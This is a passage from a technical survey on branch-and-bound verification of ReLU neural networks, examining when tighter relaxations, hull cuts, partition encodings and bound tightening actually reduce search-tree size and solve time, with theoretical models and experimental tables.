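Condition 2 is the hardest to satisfy. Mixed-integer solvers usually branch on a variable with a fractional value in the relaxation's solution, and a tighter relaxation has a different solution. In *Non-Monotonicity of Branching Rules with respect to Linear Relaxations*, Shah, Dey and Molinaro (2024) proved that for every rule that branches only on fractional variables, there is a problem where the tighter relaxation produces a larger tree. Their example has four binary variables and no feasible solution. Under the looser relaxation, the fourth variable is fractional at the root, and splitting on it makes one half of the search very short, so the tree has 11 nodes. The tighter relaxation gives that variable a whole value at every corner of its feasible region, so the rule never splits on it and has to split on the other three variables in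 every branch, which takes 15 nodes.

The increase can be exponential. Full strong branching tests every candidate split by solving the linear programs of both children, then picks the variable with the highest score, commonly the product of the two gains. Shah and colleagues applied this rule to a problem made of n identical blocks, each with two binary variables x and y. Without a cut, y scores 4.37 and x scores 0.96, so the rule splits on y. In one child x then already has an integer value, and one more split settles the other child. The whole tree has at most 4n + 1 nodes.

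Adding one cut lowers y's score to 0.86 and raises x's to 1.31, so the rule splits on x first. Both children then need a split on y, and each of those splits leaves one node open, so the number of open nodes doubles with every block. With n blocks, the tree has at least 6(2^⌊n/9⌋ − 1) nodes. For 180 blocks, the tree has at most 721 nodes without the cut and at least 6,291,450 with it, even though the cut closes about 60% of the root gap.

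Such reversals also occur in practice, mostly when a cut closes little of the gap. On 100 random knapsack problems, Shah and colleagues found that 19.8% of individual cuts enlarged the tree. When they added all the cuts found for a problem together, the tree grew in 8 cases, and in all 8 the cuts had closed at most 10% of the gap. They also tested 21 problems from a standard library with up to ten rounds of cuts. One tree grew more than twentyfold in a single round, but no tree grew once the cuts had closed more than 20% of the gap. They suggest 20% as a rule of thumb, but the 180-block problem shows that it can fail. None of these problems came from neural network verification.

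Verifiers' own branching rules also depend on the relaxation. Bunel and colleagues estimate how much the lower bound would rise if each undecided ReLU were split, and use these estimates to choose the split. This rule can branch on variables that are not fractional, so the theorem about rules restricted to fractional variables does not cover it, but it still violates condition 2.

A rule that fixes the order of splits in advance satisfies condition 2, but its trees may be very large. A rule that always found the smallest tree would also never do worse with a tighter relaxation, because any tree that proves the property with P also proves it with Q. But computing the smallest tree is intractable, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether any good, fast rule offers the same guarantee.

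### A model of tree growth

The containment proof does not show how many nodes a better bound saves. Le Bodic and Nemhauser (2015), in *An Abstract Model for Branching and its Application to Mixed Integer Programming*, supply a simple model for this. Every split raises the bound by l in one child and by r in the other, and these gains are the same throughout the tree. If the bound has to rise by G in total, the number of nodes is

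t(G) = 1 + t(G − l) + t(G − r), with t(G) = 1 when G ≤ 0.

In verification, G is the distance to the threshold. If both gains equal g, every leaf has depth d, which is G/g rounded up, and the tree has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes. The table starts from G = 10 and g = 1. Its last column gives the time per node, as a multiple of the first row's, at which the whole search would take as long as in the first row.

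| Distance to threshold | Gain per branch | Depth | Nodes | Break-even node cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2,047 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 10 | 2,047 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 511 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 9 | 1,023 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 2,047 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 12 | 8,191 | 0.25 |

Cutting the distance from 10 to 8 removes two layers and three quarters of the nodes. This reduces total time only if the time per node rises less than about fourfold. If the gain per branch also falls to 0.8, the tree is back at 2,047 nodes, and any extra time per node increases total time. Apart from rounding, the tree shrinks only if the distance falls by a larger percentage than the gain. In the second row, rounding leaves the tree the same size because the better bound does not remove a whole layer.

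Unequal gains change how much a given improvement in the root bound shrinks the tree. With gains of 1 and 3, cutting the distance from 10 to 8 reduces the tree from 119 nodes to 55, so time per node can rise only about 2.2-fold before total time increases. For large distances, each extra unit multiplies the tree size by a fixed ratio φ, the root greater than 1 of x^r − x^(r−l) − 1 = 0, where l and r are the smaller and larger gains. This ratio is about 1.47 for gains of 1 and 3, compared with 2 when both gains are 1. Jiang (2026) proved in *Sharp Logarithmic Thresholds for Cut Schedules in an Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model* that the number of leaves for a distance G lies between φ^G and φ^(G+r). Raising the root bound by Δ therefore divides the tree size by roughly φ^Δ.

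Which pair of gains gives the smaller tree can depend on the distance. Le Bodic and Nemhauser compare a variable with gains of 10 and 10 to one with gains of 2 and 49. The balanced variable gives the smaller tree for distances up to 40, but at a distance of 1,000 its tree is 323 million times larger than the other's. A relaxation that changes the balance between the two gains can therefore help on easy instances and hurt on hard ones, or the reverse.

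The model requires positive gains in both children, which splits in real verification trees do not always produce. In the two-neuron network from the first section, splitting on neuron a raised the bound by 1 in one child and by nothing in the other. Repeated splits with those gains would never finish the proof. The search finished because the next split, on neuron b, raised the bound by 1 in both children.

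### Total time and the break-even rule

The total time of a run is

tightening time + number of nodes × node cost.

Suppose the baseline visits N₁ nodes at an average cost of c₁ each. The tighter relaxation takes S seconds of extra preparation, then visits N₂ nodes at c₂ each. Tightening pays when S + N₂c₂ < N₁c₁, which is the same as

c₂/c₁ < N₁/N₂ − S/(N₂c₁).

If preparation takes no time, a tighter relaxation reduces total time as long as time per node grows by a smaller factor than the tree shrinks. In the equal-gain model, each layer removed from the tree therefore offsets one doubling of time per node.

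Preparation time lowers this limit. If the 2,047-node search takes 0.01 seconds per node, it needs 20.47 seconds. If 5 seconds of preparation reduces the tree to 511 nodes, 15.47 seconds remain for the search, or about 0.03 seconds per node, so the time per node can only triple rather than quadruple. On an easier instance with a distance of 3, the baseline visits 15 nodes in 0.15 seconds, so 5 seconds of preparation always increases the total time. The same tightening can therefore speed up the hard instances in a benchmark and slow down the easy ones.

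*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) notes that the number of subproblems often approximates total bounding time well. This approximation is reasonable for comparing branching rules under one relaxation, since the time per subproblem then changes little, but it is poor for comparing different relaxations, because the time per subproblem also changes.

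### When to stop adding cuts

Cuts can be added one round at a time, so the solver must decide when to stop. *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut* (Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) extends the branching model to cover this choice. In the model, a round of cuts raises the bound by c and adds one node to the tree, while a split raises the bound by r in both children. Removing the bottom layer of a branching tree of depth δ takes about r/c rounds of cuts and saves 2^δ nodes, so the solver should keep cutting while 2^δ is greater than r/c.

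If every round of cuts raises the bound by the same amount c, and every branching raises it by r, the smallest tree has at most about log₂(r/c) layers of branching, however far the bound has to rise. For example, if the bound has to rise by 10, with r = 1 and c = 0.1, the smallest tree uses 70 rounds of cuts followed by three layers of branching. It has 85 nodes, counting each round of cuts as one node, while branching alone would take 2,047.

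Testing one round of cuts at a time can mislead, because cuts shrink the tree only when they remove a whole layer. With a branching gain of 3, a cut gain of 1 and a distance of 29, pure branching takes 2,047 nodes. Adding one round of cuts raises the total to 2,048, but adding two lowers it to 1,025.

In practice, cuts become less effective as more are added, and they slow down every later node. Kazachkov and colleagues added up to 100 rounds of Gomory cuts, a standard general-purpose family, to 12 library problems. Successive rounds tended to raise the bound by smaller amounts, while the time to solve the linear program grew roughly in proportion to the number of cuts, or more slowly. They therefore also study a model in which round k raises the bound by c/k.

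The next table applies this model to a distance of 10, with r and c both equal to 1. Each round also increases the time for every later node by 5% of the original time per node. The last column gives total time in units of that original time per node.

| Rounds of cuts | Layers of branching left | Nodes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,047 | 2,047 |
| 4 | 8 | 515 | 618 |
| 11 | 7 | 266 | 409 |
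| 31 | 6 | 158 | 378 |
| 83 | 5 | 146 | 578 |
| 227 | 4 | 258 | 1,892 |

The tree is smallest after 83 rounds of cuts, but the run is fastest when it stops after 31. After 83 rounds, each node takes more than five times as long as at the start, which outweighs the 12 nodes saved. Continuing to 227 rounds would lose almost all the benefit of cutting.

Kazachkov and colleagues also prove two general results for cuts of constant strength. If the time per node grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of cuts, the fastest tree for any sufficiently hard problem includes at least one cut. For any given problem, pure branching is fastest if the time per node rises steeply enough as cuts are added.

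Cuts that get progressively weaker slow the growth of the tree, but the growth remains exponential. In the setting of the table, Jiang's formula implies that each extra unit of distance multiplies the size of the smallest tree by about 1.5, compared with 2 for pure branching. The growth becomes polynomial only if a polynomial number of cuts can reduce the remaining distance to roughly the logarithm of the original distance.

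Han and Kazachkov (2026) prove in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model* that if both children gain equally from branching, some fastest tree has all its cuts at the root, even after counting the time to generate them. If the gains are unequal, cutting later can be faster. In their example, the branching gains are 3 and 4, a round of cuts gains 2, and the distance is 9. One round raises the time per node from 1 to 1.3. Cutting at the root gives a tree of 10 nodes that takes 12.7 units of time, while branching first and cutting lower down gives 11 nodes but takes only 12.2.

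All these models assume that cuts leave the gain per branch unchanged, which is doubtful in verification.

### Why the advantage shrinks down the tree

Zhang and colleagues explain that each split removes one neuron's relaxation error. Once the verifier has fixed every unstable neuron, any two valid relaxations that are exact for fixed neurons give the same bound. A tighter relaxation's advantage at the root therefore disappears by the bottom of a fully split branch.

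Starting from a tighter root bound lowers a relaxation's average gain per split. Suppose P and Q have root bounds of −10 and −8, and ten splits along some branch fix every unstable neuron and bring both bounds to 0. P's bound rises by 10 and Q's by 8, so their average gains are 1 and 0.8. The earlier table showed no saving for these figures.

The verifier usually discards a node before fixing every neuron, so it also matters how quickly a tighter relaxation loses its advantage as the verifier splits neurons. In a full binary tree of depth 10, the bottom three layers contain 1,792 of the 2,047 nodes. A relaxation that is much tighter near the root but hardly any tighter after eight splits spares the verifier few of those nodes.

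The two-neuron network shows the effect on a small scale. Its margin is 2.5 − a − b, and a + b never exceeds 2, so a + b ≤ 2.75 is a valid inequality. Adding this cut raises the root bound from −0.5 to −0.25, halving its distance to the threshold. The child with a inactive has a bound of 0.5 with or without the cut, so its gain over the root falls from 1 to 0.75. The child with a active now has a bound of −0.25 and must still be split on b. Both bounds after that split are again 0.5, so the verifier visits five nodes with or without the cut.

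*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes updating pre-activation bounds at each node as common practice. These updates may stabilise neurons that the verifier has not split, which can make the advantage of a tighter relaxation fade sooner. If the updates already remove most of the error that a cut would have removed, the cut adds little below the first few levels of the search tree.

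### Lower bounds on tree size

Better branching cannot always make up for a loose relaxation. Dey and colleagues prove this with the cross-polytope, a region inside the n-dimensional unit cube. It contains every point whose coordinates are all 0, ½ or 1, except the cube's corners.

To prove that the cross-polytope contains no 0/1 point, a branch-and-bound tree must make the feasible region of every leaf empty. Suppose two different 0/1 points satisfy the branching constraints of the same leaf. Their midpoint also satisfies them and has at least one coordinate equal to ½, so it lies in the cross-polytope and the leaf's feasible region is not empty. Each leaf can therefore cover at most one of the 2^n 0/1 points, so the tree needs at least 2^n leaves and 2^(n+1) − 1 nodes, whatever the branching order.

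The bound applies to solvers that can split on integer combinations of variables, including those that split on only one variable at a time. Dey and colleagues prove similar exponential bounds for packing, set-cover and travelling salesman problems. For the cross-polytope, an exponential bound holds with high probability even after adding Gaussian noise to the constraints, so the difficulty does not depend on precisely chosen coefficients.

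None of these programs encodes a neural network, but small ReLU networks can behave the same way. Take n copies of the two-neuron network, each with its own two inputs, and let the margin be

0.5 + (2 − a₁ − b₁) + … + (2 − aₙ − bₙ).

Each bracket has a true minimum of 0, so the true minimum margin is 0.5 and the property holds. In the LP relaxation, each bracket has a minimum of −1 until the verifier fixes either one of its two neurons as inactive or both as active. A single unresolved bracket keeps the bound at or below −0.5, so the verifier has to resolve all n brackets at every leaf.

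Resolving one bracket takes three leaves, and the brackets share no inputs, so the smallest tree possible with any order of ReLU splits has 3^n leaves and 2 × 3^n − 1 nodes, or 118,097 nodes for ten copies. Recomputing the pre-activation bounds after each split does not help, because each neuron's bounds stay at −2 and 2 until the verifier fixes that neuron. Adding the cut aᵢ + bᵢ ≤ 2 for each copy, however, raises the root bound to 0.5 and proves the property without branching. Each cut involves two neurons, so the convex barrier of the previous section does not apply to it.

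A lower bound of this kind applies to branch and bound with one particular relaxation. It shows that tightening can save an exponential number of nodes on some networks, but it does not establish whether trained networks have this structure.

### NP-hardness

Verification is NP-hard whether or not the method is branch and bound. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. The problem remains hard even for severely restricted networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is coNP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons per layer.

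These results imply that, unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation leaves some true properties unproved at the root. A polynomial-time relaxation with a positive root bound for every true property would solve the verification problem in polynomial time.

Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation also has large root gaps on some networks. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* encodes logical formulas with m clauses as networks and shows that it is NP-hard to tell whether the minimum output is 0 or at least about m/8. A polynomial-time relaxation could separate the two cases if its root gap always stayed a fixed fraction below m/8, so its worst root gaps must grow with m.

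Small random changes to the weights do not make all these networks easy to verify either. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/2,048 to every weight and bias of a network with one hidden layer. The construction separates the safe and unsafe cases by a margin that grows with the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the correct answer. An always-correct verifier that took polynomial time on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give a fast randomised algorithm for all NP problems, which most complexity theorists believe does not exist.

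NP-hardness does not establish how much faster than polynomially solve time must grow, and it concerns the hardest networks rather than typical ones. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.

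## Experiments that change how each ReLU is encoded

The most direct way to test whether tightness affects solve time is to keep the network, property and solver the same and change only the constraints that describe each ReLU. The true minimum margin then stays fixed, so any increase in the root bound reduces the root gap by the same amount. But a tighter encoding also needs more variables or constraints than big-M, which makes the linear program at each node larger, and the solver may simplify the problem, add cuts and branch differently.

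### The convex hull of a neuron

The convex hull of a neuron is tighter than the big-M relaxation because it uses the bounds on each input as well as the bounds on the pre-activation value. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with the neuron y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), where x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 1.

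The ReLU's pre-activation bounds are −1.5 and 0.5. At the input (1, 0), its pre-activation value is −0.5, so its true output is 0. The big-M relaxation requires y ≤ 0.5z and y ≤ 1 − 1.5z at this input, so y can be as large as 0.25 when z = 0.5.

The convex hull allows only the true output, y = 0, at this input, because (1, 0) is a corner of the unit square and so is not an average of other points in the square. The inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂, for example, removes the false output. It is valid because x₁ is at most 1, so the true output is at most max(0, x₂ − 0.5), which never exceeds 0.5x₂ when x₂ is between 0 and 1.

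At each point in the square, the highest output is (x₁ + x₂)/4 under big-M and half the smaller input under the hull. The difference is |x₁ − x₂|/4, which is 0 on the diagonal and largest at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The big-M constraints depend only on the sum of the inputs, so they allow the same outputs at (1, 0) as at (0.5, 0.5).

This error can be very large for a neuron with many inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 784 inputs, each between −0.1 and 0.1. If the inputs alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, their sum is 0 and the hull forces the output to be 0, but big-M allows outputs up to 39.2.

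The hull also removes the need for branching in the two-neuron network of the first section. For a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, it gives a ≤ 1 + x₂ and b ≤ 1 − x₂. So a + b ≤ 2, and the root bound is 0.5, the true minimum. The hull also proves the property at the root for any number of independent copies of the network, whereas the big-M tree grows exponentially with the number of copies.

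The relaxation is rarely exact for larger networks, because even with the convex hull of every neuron, it can still allow combinations of a layer's outputs that the network cannot produce.

### Two encodings of the hull

The extended encoding gives each neuron two copies of its inputs, p for the inactive state and q for the active state. Let L and U be the limits on the inputs x, w the weights and c the bias. The constraints are:

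- x = p + q
- (1 − z)L ≤ p ≤ (1 − z)U
- zL ≤ q ≤ zU
- w·p + c(1 − z) ≤ 0
- y = w·q + cz, with y ≥ 0

When z = 1, p is 0, q equals x, and y equals the pre-activation value. When z = 0, q and y are both 0. At x = (1, 0) in the example, q₂ must be 0 because x₂ is 0, and q₁ is at most z. So y = q₁ + q₂ − 1.5z is at most −0.5z. Since y cannot be negative, z and y must both be 0, even in the relaxation.

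The disadvantage of the extended encoding is that every neuron needs a separate copy of each of its inputs, even if the solver computes p as x − q. Excluding the output layer, a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 984 continuous variables with big-M and 89,384 with the extended encoding.

Anderson and colleagues derived an equally tight encoding with no extra variables. It has one inequality for every subset I of the neuron's inputs:

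y ≤ Σ_{i in I} wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) + (c + Σ_{i not in I} wᵢUᵢ)·z

If a weight is negative, Lᵢ and Uᵢ swap. The inequalities for the full set of inputs and the empty set are the two upper limits of the big-M encoding. A neuron with 784 inputs has 2^784 of these inequalities, and none is redundant.

There are too many of these inequalities for a solver to list, but finding the most violated one takes a single pass over the inputs. Given the current solution of the relaxation, each input adds wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ(1 − z)) to the right-hand side if it belongs to I, and wᵢUᵢz if it doesn't. Choosing the smaller term for each input gives the lowest possible right-hand side. If y exceeds it, the solver adds that inequality as a cut. Otherwise, the current solution satisfies the whole family.

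In the example, the solution to remove has the input (1, 0), y = 0.25 and z = 0.5. The two terms are 1 and 0.5 for x₁, and 0 and 0.5 for x₂. The smaller terms add up to 0.5 and the bias contributes −0.75, so the right-hand side is −0.25. This is less than y, so the solver adds the cut y ≤ x₂ − 0.5z. Summing this cut and y ≤ 0.5z gives the earlier inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂.

### Tests on MNIST classifiers

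Anderson and colleagues tested both encodings on a small digit classifier with 676 ReLUs in a convolutional layer and 16 in a dense layer. They chose 100 test images, each with a random rival label, and let every pixel change by up to 0.1. Gurobi 7.5.2 ran on a single thread for up to 1,800 seconds and had to find the exact optimum, not just its sign.

Anderson and colleagues also trained a network of the same design with L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights. This raised the average share of stable ReLUs from 27.8% to 73.1%. The times below are shifted geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme values.

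| Encoding | Gurobi's own cuts | Standard training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big-M | on | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M | off | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Big-M with hull cuts | off | 174 s | 9 s |
| Extended | on | 890 s | 1,120 s |

On the network with standard training, hull cuts were seven times faster than big-M with Gurobi's default settings. The true speedup is probably larger, because big-M hit the time limit on 79 of the 100 instances. Hull cuts were fastest on 81 instances, the extended encoding on 6 and big-M on none. On the regularised network, hull cuts were fastest on all 100 instances and solved each within 120 seconds.

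The sevenfold figure compares hull cuts with Gurobi's own cuts, because Anderson and colleagues turned Gurobi's cuts off when they added hull cuts. With Gurobi's cuts off in both runs, hull cuts reduced the average time at least tenfold on the standard network and about 180-fold on the regularised one. This comparison is a better measure of what hull cuts add to big-M. Big-M normally relies heavily on Gurobi's cuts. Without them, it timed out on every instance of the standard network, with an average remaining optimality gap of 125.6%, compared with 6.03% when they were on.

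The results for the extended encoding show that a tight relaxation does not by itself make solving fast. This encoding is equivalent to including every hull inequality from the start, whereas the runs with hull cuts add only some of them. Yet it was about five times slower than hull cuts on the standard network and 122 times slower on the regularised one, where it also took 2.6 times as long as big-M. As possible reasons, Anderson and colleagues mention the encoding's size and a common belief among optimisation specialists that such encodings cause degeneracy, in which the simplex method takes many steps without improving the solution.

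The experiment on a larger network, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 100 neurons, compared only the bounds before branching. Each pixel could change by up to 10/256. The optimisation problem maximises the rival class's score minus the correct class's score, so the signs in the table are reversed to give bounds on the correct class's margin.

| Method | Bound before branching | Time |
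|---|---|---|
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts off | −302 | 3 s |
| Big-M with hull cuts, Gurobi's cuts off | −255 | 8 s |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts on | −247 | 613 s |
| Big-M, Gurobi's cuts on, stopped early | −290 | 15 s |
| Extended | none | 1,800 s |

Gurobi's general-purpose cuts produced a slightly better bound than the hull cuts but took 75 times as long. The hull cuts removed only about 15% of the distance to the threshold, and the experiment does not show whether they would make a full search finish earlier. Gurobi could not solve even the LP relaxation of the extended encoding within 30 minutes.

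### Moving from big-M to the hull in steps

In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) construct a range of encodings between these extremes. They sort a neuron's inputs by weight, divide them into N groups of equal size, called partitions, and compute each group's weighted sum. They then apply the extended encoding to these N sums instead of the individual inputs, so each neuron needs only N extra variables.

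The relaxation is the same as big-M's when the number of partitions, N, is one, and is the convex hull when each input has its own partition. Splitting any partition in two makes the neuron's relaxation strictly tighter. In most of the networks tested, the four partitions come from splitting each of the two in half, so the relaxation gets strictly tighter from N = 1 to 2 to 4. This allows a dose-response test. If only tightness mattered, results would keep improving as N increased.

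The next table shows their verification results for two convolutional networks, CNN1 and CNN2. CNN2 has twice as many channels in each convolutional layer. Gurobi 9.1 ran for up to an hour on each of 100 images and stopped once it had determined the sign of the optimum. Each cell gives the number of instances solved, followed by the mean time on instances solved with all three encodings.

| Network | Largest pixel change | Big-M (N = 1) | N = 2 | N = 4 |
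|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN1 | 0.050 | 82 (199 s) | 92 (27 s) | 90 (52 s) |
| MNIST CNN1 | 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
| MNIST CNN2 | 0.075 | 21 (667 s) | 36 (161 s) | 31 (306 s) |
| MNIST CNN2 | 0.100 | 1 (505 s) | 5 (135 s) | 5 (246 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN1 | 0.007 | 99 (101 s) | 100 (26 s) | 99 (45 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN1 | 0.010 | 98 (119 s) | 100 (26 s) | 100 (45 s) |
| CIFAR-10 CNN2 | 0.007 | 80 (301 s) | 95 (85 s) | 68 (929 s) |
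| CIFAR-10 CNN2 | 0.010 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |

Two partitions gave the shortest mean time in every row, and no other encoding solved more instances. On CIFAR-10 CNN2, four partitions did worse than big-M. With a largest pixel change of 0.007 on that network, big-M solved 80 instances, two partitions solved 95 and four solved 68. Moving from two partitions to four tightened the relaxation but made the mean solve time about eleven times longer. By the break-even rule, either the time per node grew by a larger factor than the search tree shrank, or the tree did not shrink.

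Different cut settings confound the comparison with big-M. Tsay and colleagues turned off Gurobi's cuts for the partition encodings because the cuts did not seem to help, but left them on for big-M, where turning them off helped on some problems and hurt on others. Some of the improvement from 80 to 95 may therefore come from this setting. It does not explain the fall from 95 to 68, because the cuts were off in both cases.

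The best number of partitions also depends on the problem. In a second task, the solver had to find the exact largest advantage a rival label could have when the pixel changes added up to at most 5. For a CIFAR-10 network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it solved 62 instances with big-M, 69 with two partitions and 85 with four. Two partitions worked best on the easier instances and larger numbers worked better on the harder ones, but performance declined from about seven partitions onward. Tsay and colleagues suggest that easy problems benefit more from small linear programs because they need few search nodes.

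An MNIST network of the same size shows the decline over a wider range. The table also includes a version of each encoding that has the same relaxation but uses 2^N inequalities per neuron instead of the extra variables.

| Partitions | Solved with extra variables | Solved with 2^N inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (big-M) | 38 | |
| 2 | 59 | 41 |
| 4 | 48 | |
| 5 | 45 | 7 |
| 10 | 31 | 0 |
| 20 | 22 | too large to build |

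The encodings with 10 and 20 partitions are tighter than big-M but solved fewer instances. With five partitions, the version with extra variables solved 45 instances and the version with inequalities solved 7, although both have the same relaxation. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that the form of an encoding affects solve time separately from its tightness. The ranking is the reverse of that in Anderson and colleagues' experiment, where extra variables did worse than inequalities. The difference is that Anderson and colleagues' solver added inequalities only when the current solution violated them, while the version with inequalities here includes them all from the start.

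Performance also depends on how the weights are grouped. Tsay and colleagues tried random groups and groups that mixed large and small weights. Both did worse than groups of similar weights, and their results deteriorated as N grew. After bound tightening, big-M outperformed both, even though any division into two or more groups is tighter than big-M.

### Adding hull cuts selectively

A solver can also keep a small encoding and add a few hull inequalities. Before the main solve, Tsay and colleagues solved the relaxation once and added the most violated hull inequality for each neuron. When the task was to find the largest advantage for a rival, these cuts shortened big-M's mean solve time in all eight test settings. They also increased the number of instances solved in five settings, for example from 68 to 91 on the MNIST version of CNN1. But in the two CIFAR-10 settings, big-M solved fewer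 instances with the cuts, 45 instead of 62 and 11 instead of 23.

In the verification runs, adding the same cuts to big-M reduced the number of instances solved in seven of the eight settings and left it unchanged in the other. The mean time rose in all seven settings with enough solved instances to compare. The largest slowdown was on CIFAR-10 CNN1 with pixel changes of up to 0.010, where the mean time rose from 67 to 599 seconds and the number solved fell from 98 to 80. The cuts made little consistent difference to the two-partition encoding.

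It is unclear why the cuts helped big-M on one task and hurt it on the other. Tightened pre-activation bounds leave less for a cut to remove, and all the verification runs used them, but so did the MNIST CNN1 runs that the cuts improved. The tasks also differ in the shape of the allowed input region and in when the solver can stop.

A solver can instead add cuts during the search. Tsay and colleagues had it add the most violated hull inequality for each neuron at one in every k nodes. The cuts helped, if at all, only when k was fairly large, and the partition encodings often did just as well without them.

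Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, which presents Venus, a verifier that runs on Gurobi. Venus adds hull cuts, as well as dependency cuts that encode relations such as "if this neuron is inactive, that one must be active". Because many cuts can slow the solver, Venus adds them at only a fraction of the points where Gurobi hands control to outside code. On 100 MNIST images, average time was lowest when this fraction was between 0.00014 and 0.00025, or about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 points.

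Tsay and colleagues cite this result as evidence about hull cuts, but Botoeva and colleagues varied how often Venus ran its dependency analysis. The best frequency therefore depends on both the time needed to find dependencies and the burden of extra constraints, and it might be different for hull cuts alone.

A separate test in the same study tested hull cuts alone on a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. Plain big-M solved 98 of the 100 images in 13,555 seconds, including time-outs. With hull cuts, Venus solved all 100 in 6,778 seconds. But on the images that every tested configuration solved, the total fell only from 3,701 to 3,460 seconds, or about 6%. Nearly all the saving came from the few hardest images, where big-M either timed out or needed a long search.

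### Presolve, default cuts and branching

Gurobi processes two encodings differently even with identical settings. Presolve and default cuts can remove part of the difference between the encodings before the search starts, as the cuts did in Anderson and colleagues' larger network. A new encoding can also change which variables Gurobi splits, and Shah and colleagues proved that this alone can make the search tree larger.

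Tsay and colleagues' tables give solve times and counts of solved instances, but not root bounds or node counts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether using four partitions failed on CIFAR-10 CNN2 because each node took longer or because the search tree had more nodes. The experiments in this section used Gurobi versions 7.5.2 to 9.1, and later changes to presolve or cuts could affect how the encodings compare.

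### Binarised networks

Kim and Luedtke (2025) report the relaxation gap, the number of nodes and the solve time together in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*. They used Gurobi 10.0.3 on networks whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose hidden neurons have only two possible outputs. These neurons are not ReLUs, but the standard program for them also has big-M constraints, and the convex hull of a single neuron also has exponentially many inequalities.

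Kim and Luedtke trained nine digit classifiers with two to four hidden layers. They compared the standard program with three strengthened versions, with an hour for each instance:

- **Hull cuts:** They repeatedly solved the LP relaxation and added the most violated hull inequalities for each neuron, stopping when no violated ones remained or the bound had almost stopped improving.
- **Fixed neurons:** Working forward from the input, they checked whether each neuron's output was the same for every allowed input, and fixed it if so.
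- **Fixed neurons and pair inequalities:** They also looked for combinations of outputs that two neurons in the same layer could never produce, and added an inequality to exclude each one.

The table's results cover 445 instances, except for the LP gaps, which are averages for each network. Kim and Luedtke divided the gaps by a simple upper bound on the objective because the optimum can be close to zero. Node counts and solve times are shifted geometric means that include the nodes explored and time spent on unsolved instances up to the time limit.

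| | Standard | Hull cuts | Fixed neurons | Fixed neurons and pair inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average LP gap, by network | 116–180% | 116–180% | 33–109% | 14–32% |
| Nodes | 9,228 | 9,501 | 78 | 7.3 |
| Verification time | 212 s | 259 s | 41 s | 25.5 s |
| Instances solved | 376 | 370 | 388 | 431 |

Hull cuts left the gap and the number of nodes almost unchanged and increased solve time by 22%. An encoding can therefore be tighter for each neuron without giving a noticeably better bound at the output. On an earlier set of instances, from the researchers who first described this hull, the cuts reduced the gap modestly but did not save time.

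The other two methods reduced the gap substantially, and the number of nodes also fell. But besides changing how a single neuron is encoded, they carry information forward from earlier layers, and fixing a neuron removes a binary variable, which can shrink the tree even if the root bound stays the same. With both methods together, the number of nodes fell more than 1,200-fold but the time fell only about eightfold. Generating the inequalities alone took about 15 seconds per instance.

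## Experiments that change the bounds on neuron inputs

Narrower pre-activation bounds tighten the relaxation by shrinking the triangle around each unstable ReLU, without changing the encoding. Unlike the tighter encodings of the previous section, they add no variables or constraints, and each neuron that becomes stable loses its binary variable, so the linear program at each node stays the same size or shrinks. Nearly all the added time is spent computing the bounds, before the search begins.

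### How verifiers compute the bounds

The example in the first section has two hidden neurons, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Here we add a neuron in the next layer with the pre-activation value s = a + b − 2.5. Since a + b ranges from 0 to 2, s ranges from −2.5 to −0.5 and the new neuron is always inactive. Only some of the methods below can detect this.

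Interval arithmetic computes bounds one layer at a time, letting each input take its worst value independently of the others. Here a and b each range from 0 to 2, so the upper bound on s is 1.5, even though a and b cannot both be 2.

Linear bound propagation tracks such dependencies. It places one line above each ReLU and one below, then substitutes backwards through the layers until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 for a and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 for b. Their sum is x₁ + 2, so s is at most 0.5. Each lower line passes through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With slope 0 for both neurons, the lower bound on s is −2.5, which is the true minimum, but with slope 1 for both it is −4.5. CROWN picks 0 or 1 for each neuron by a simple rule, while α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient descent. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that such methods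 can process many subproblems in parallel, which suits them to graphics processors.

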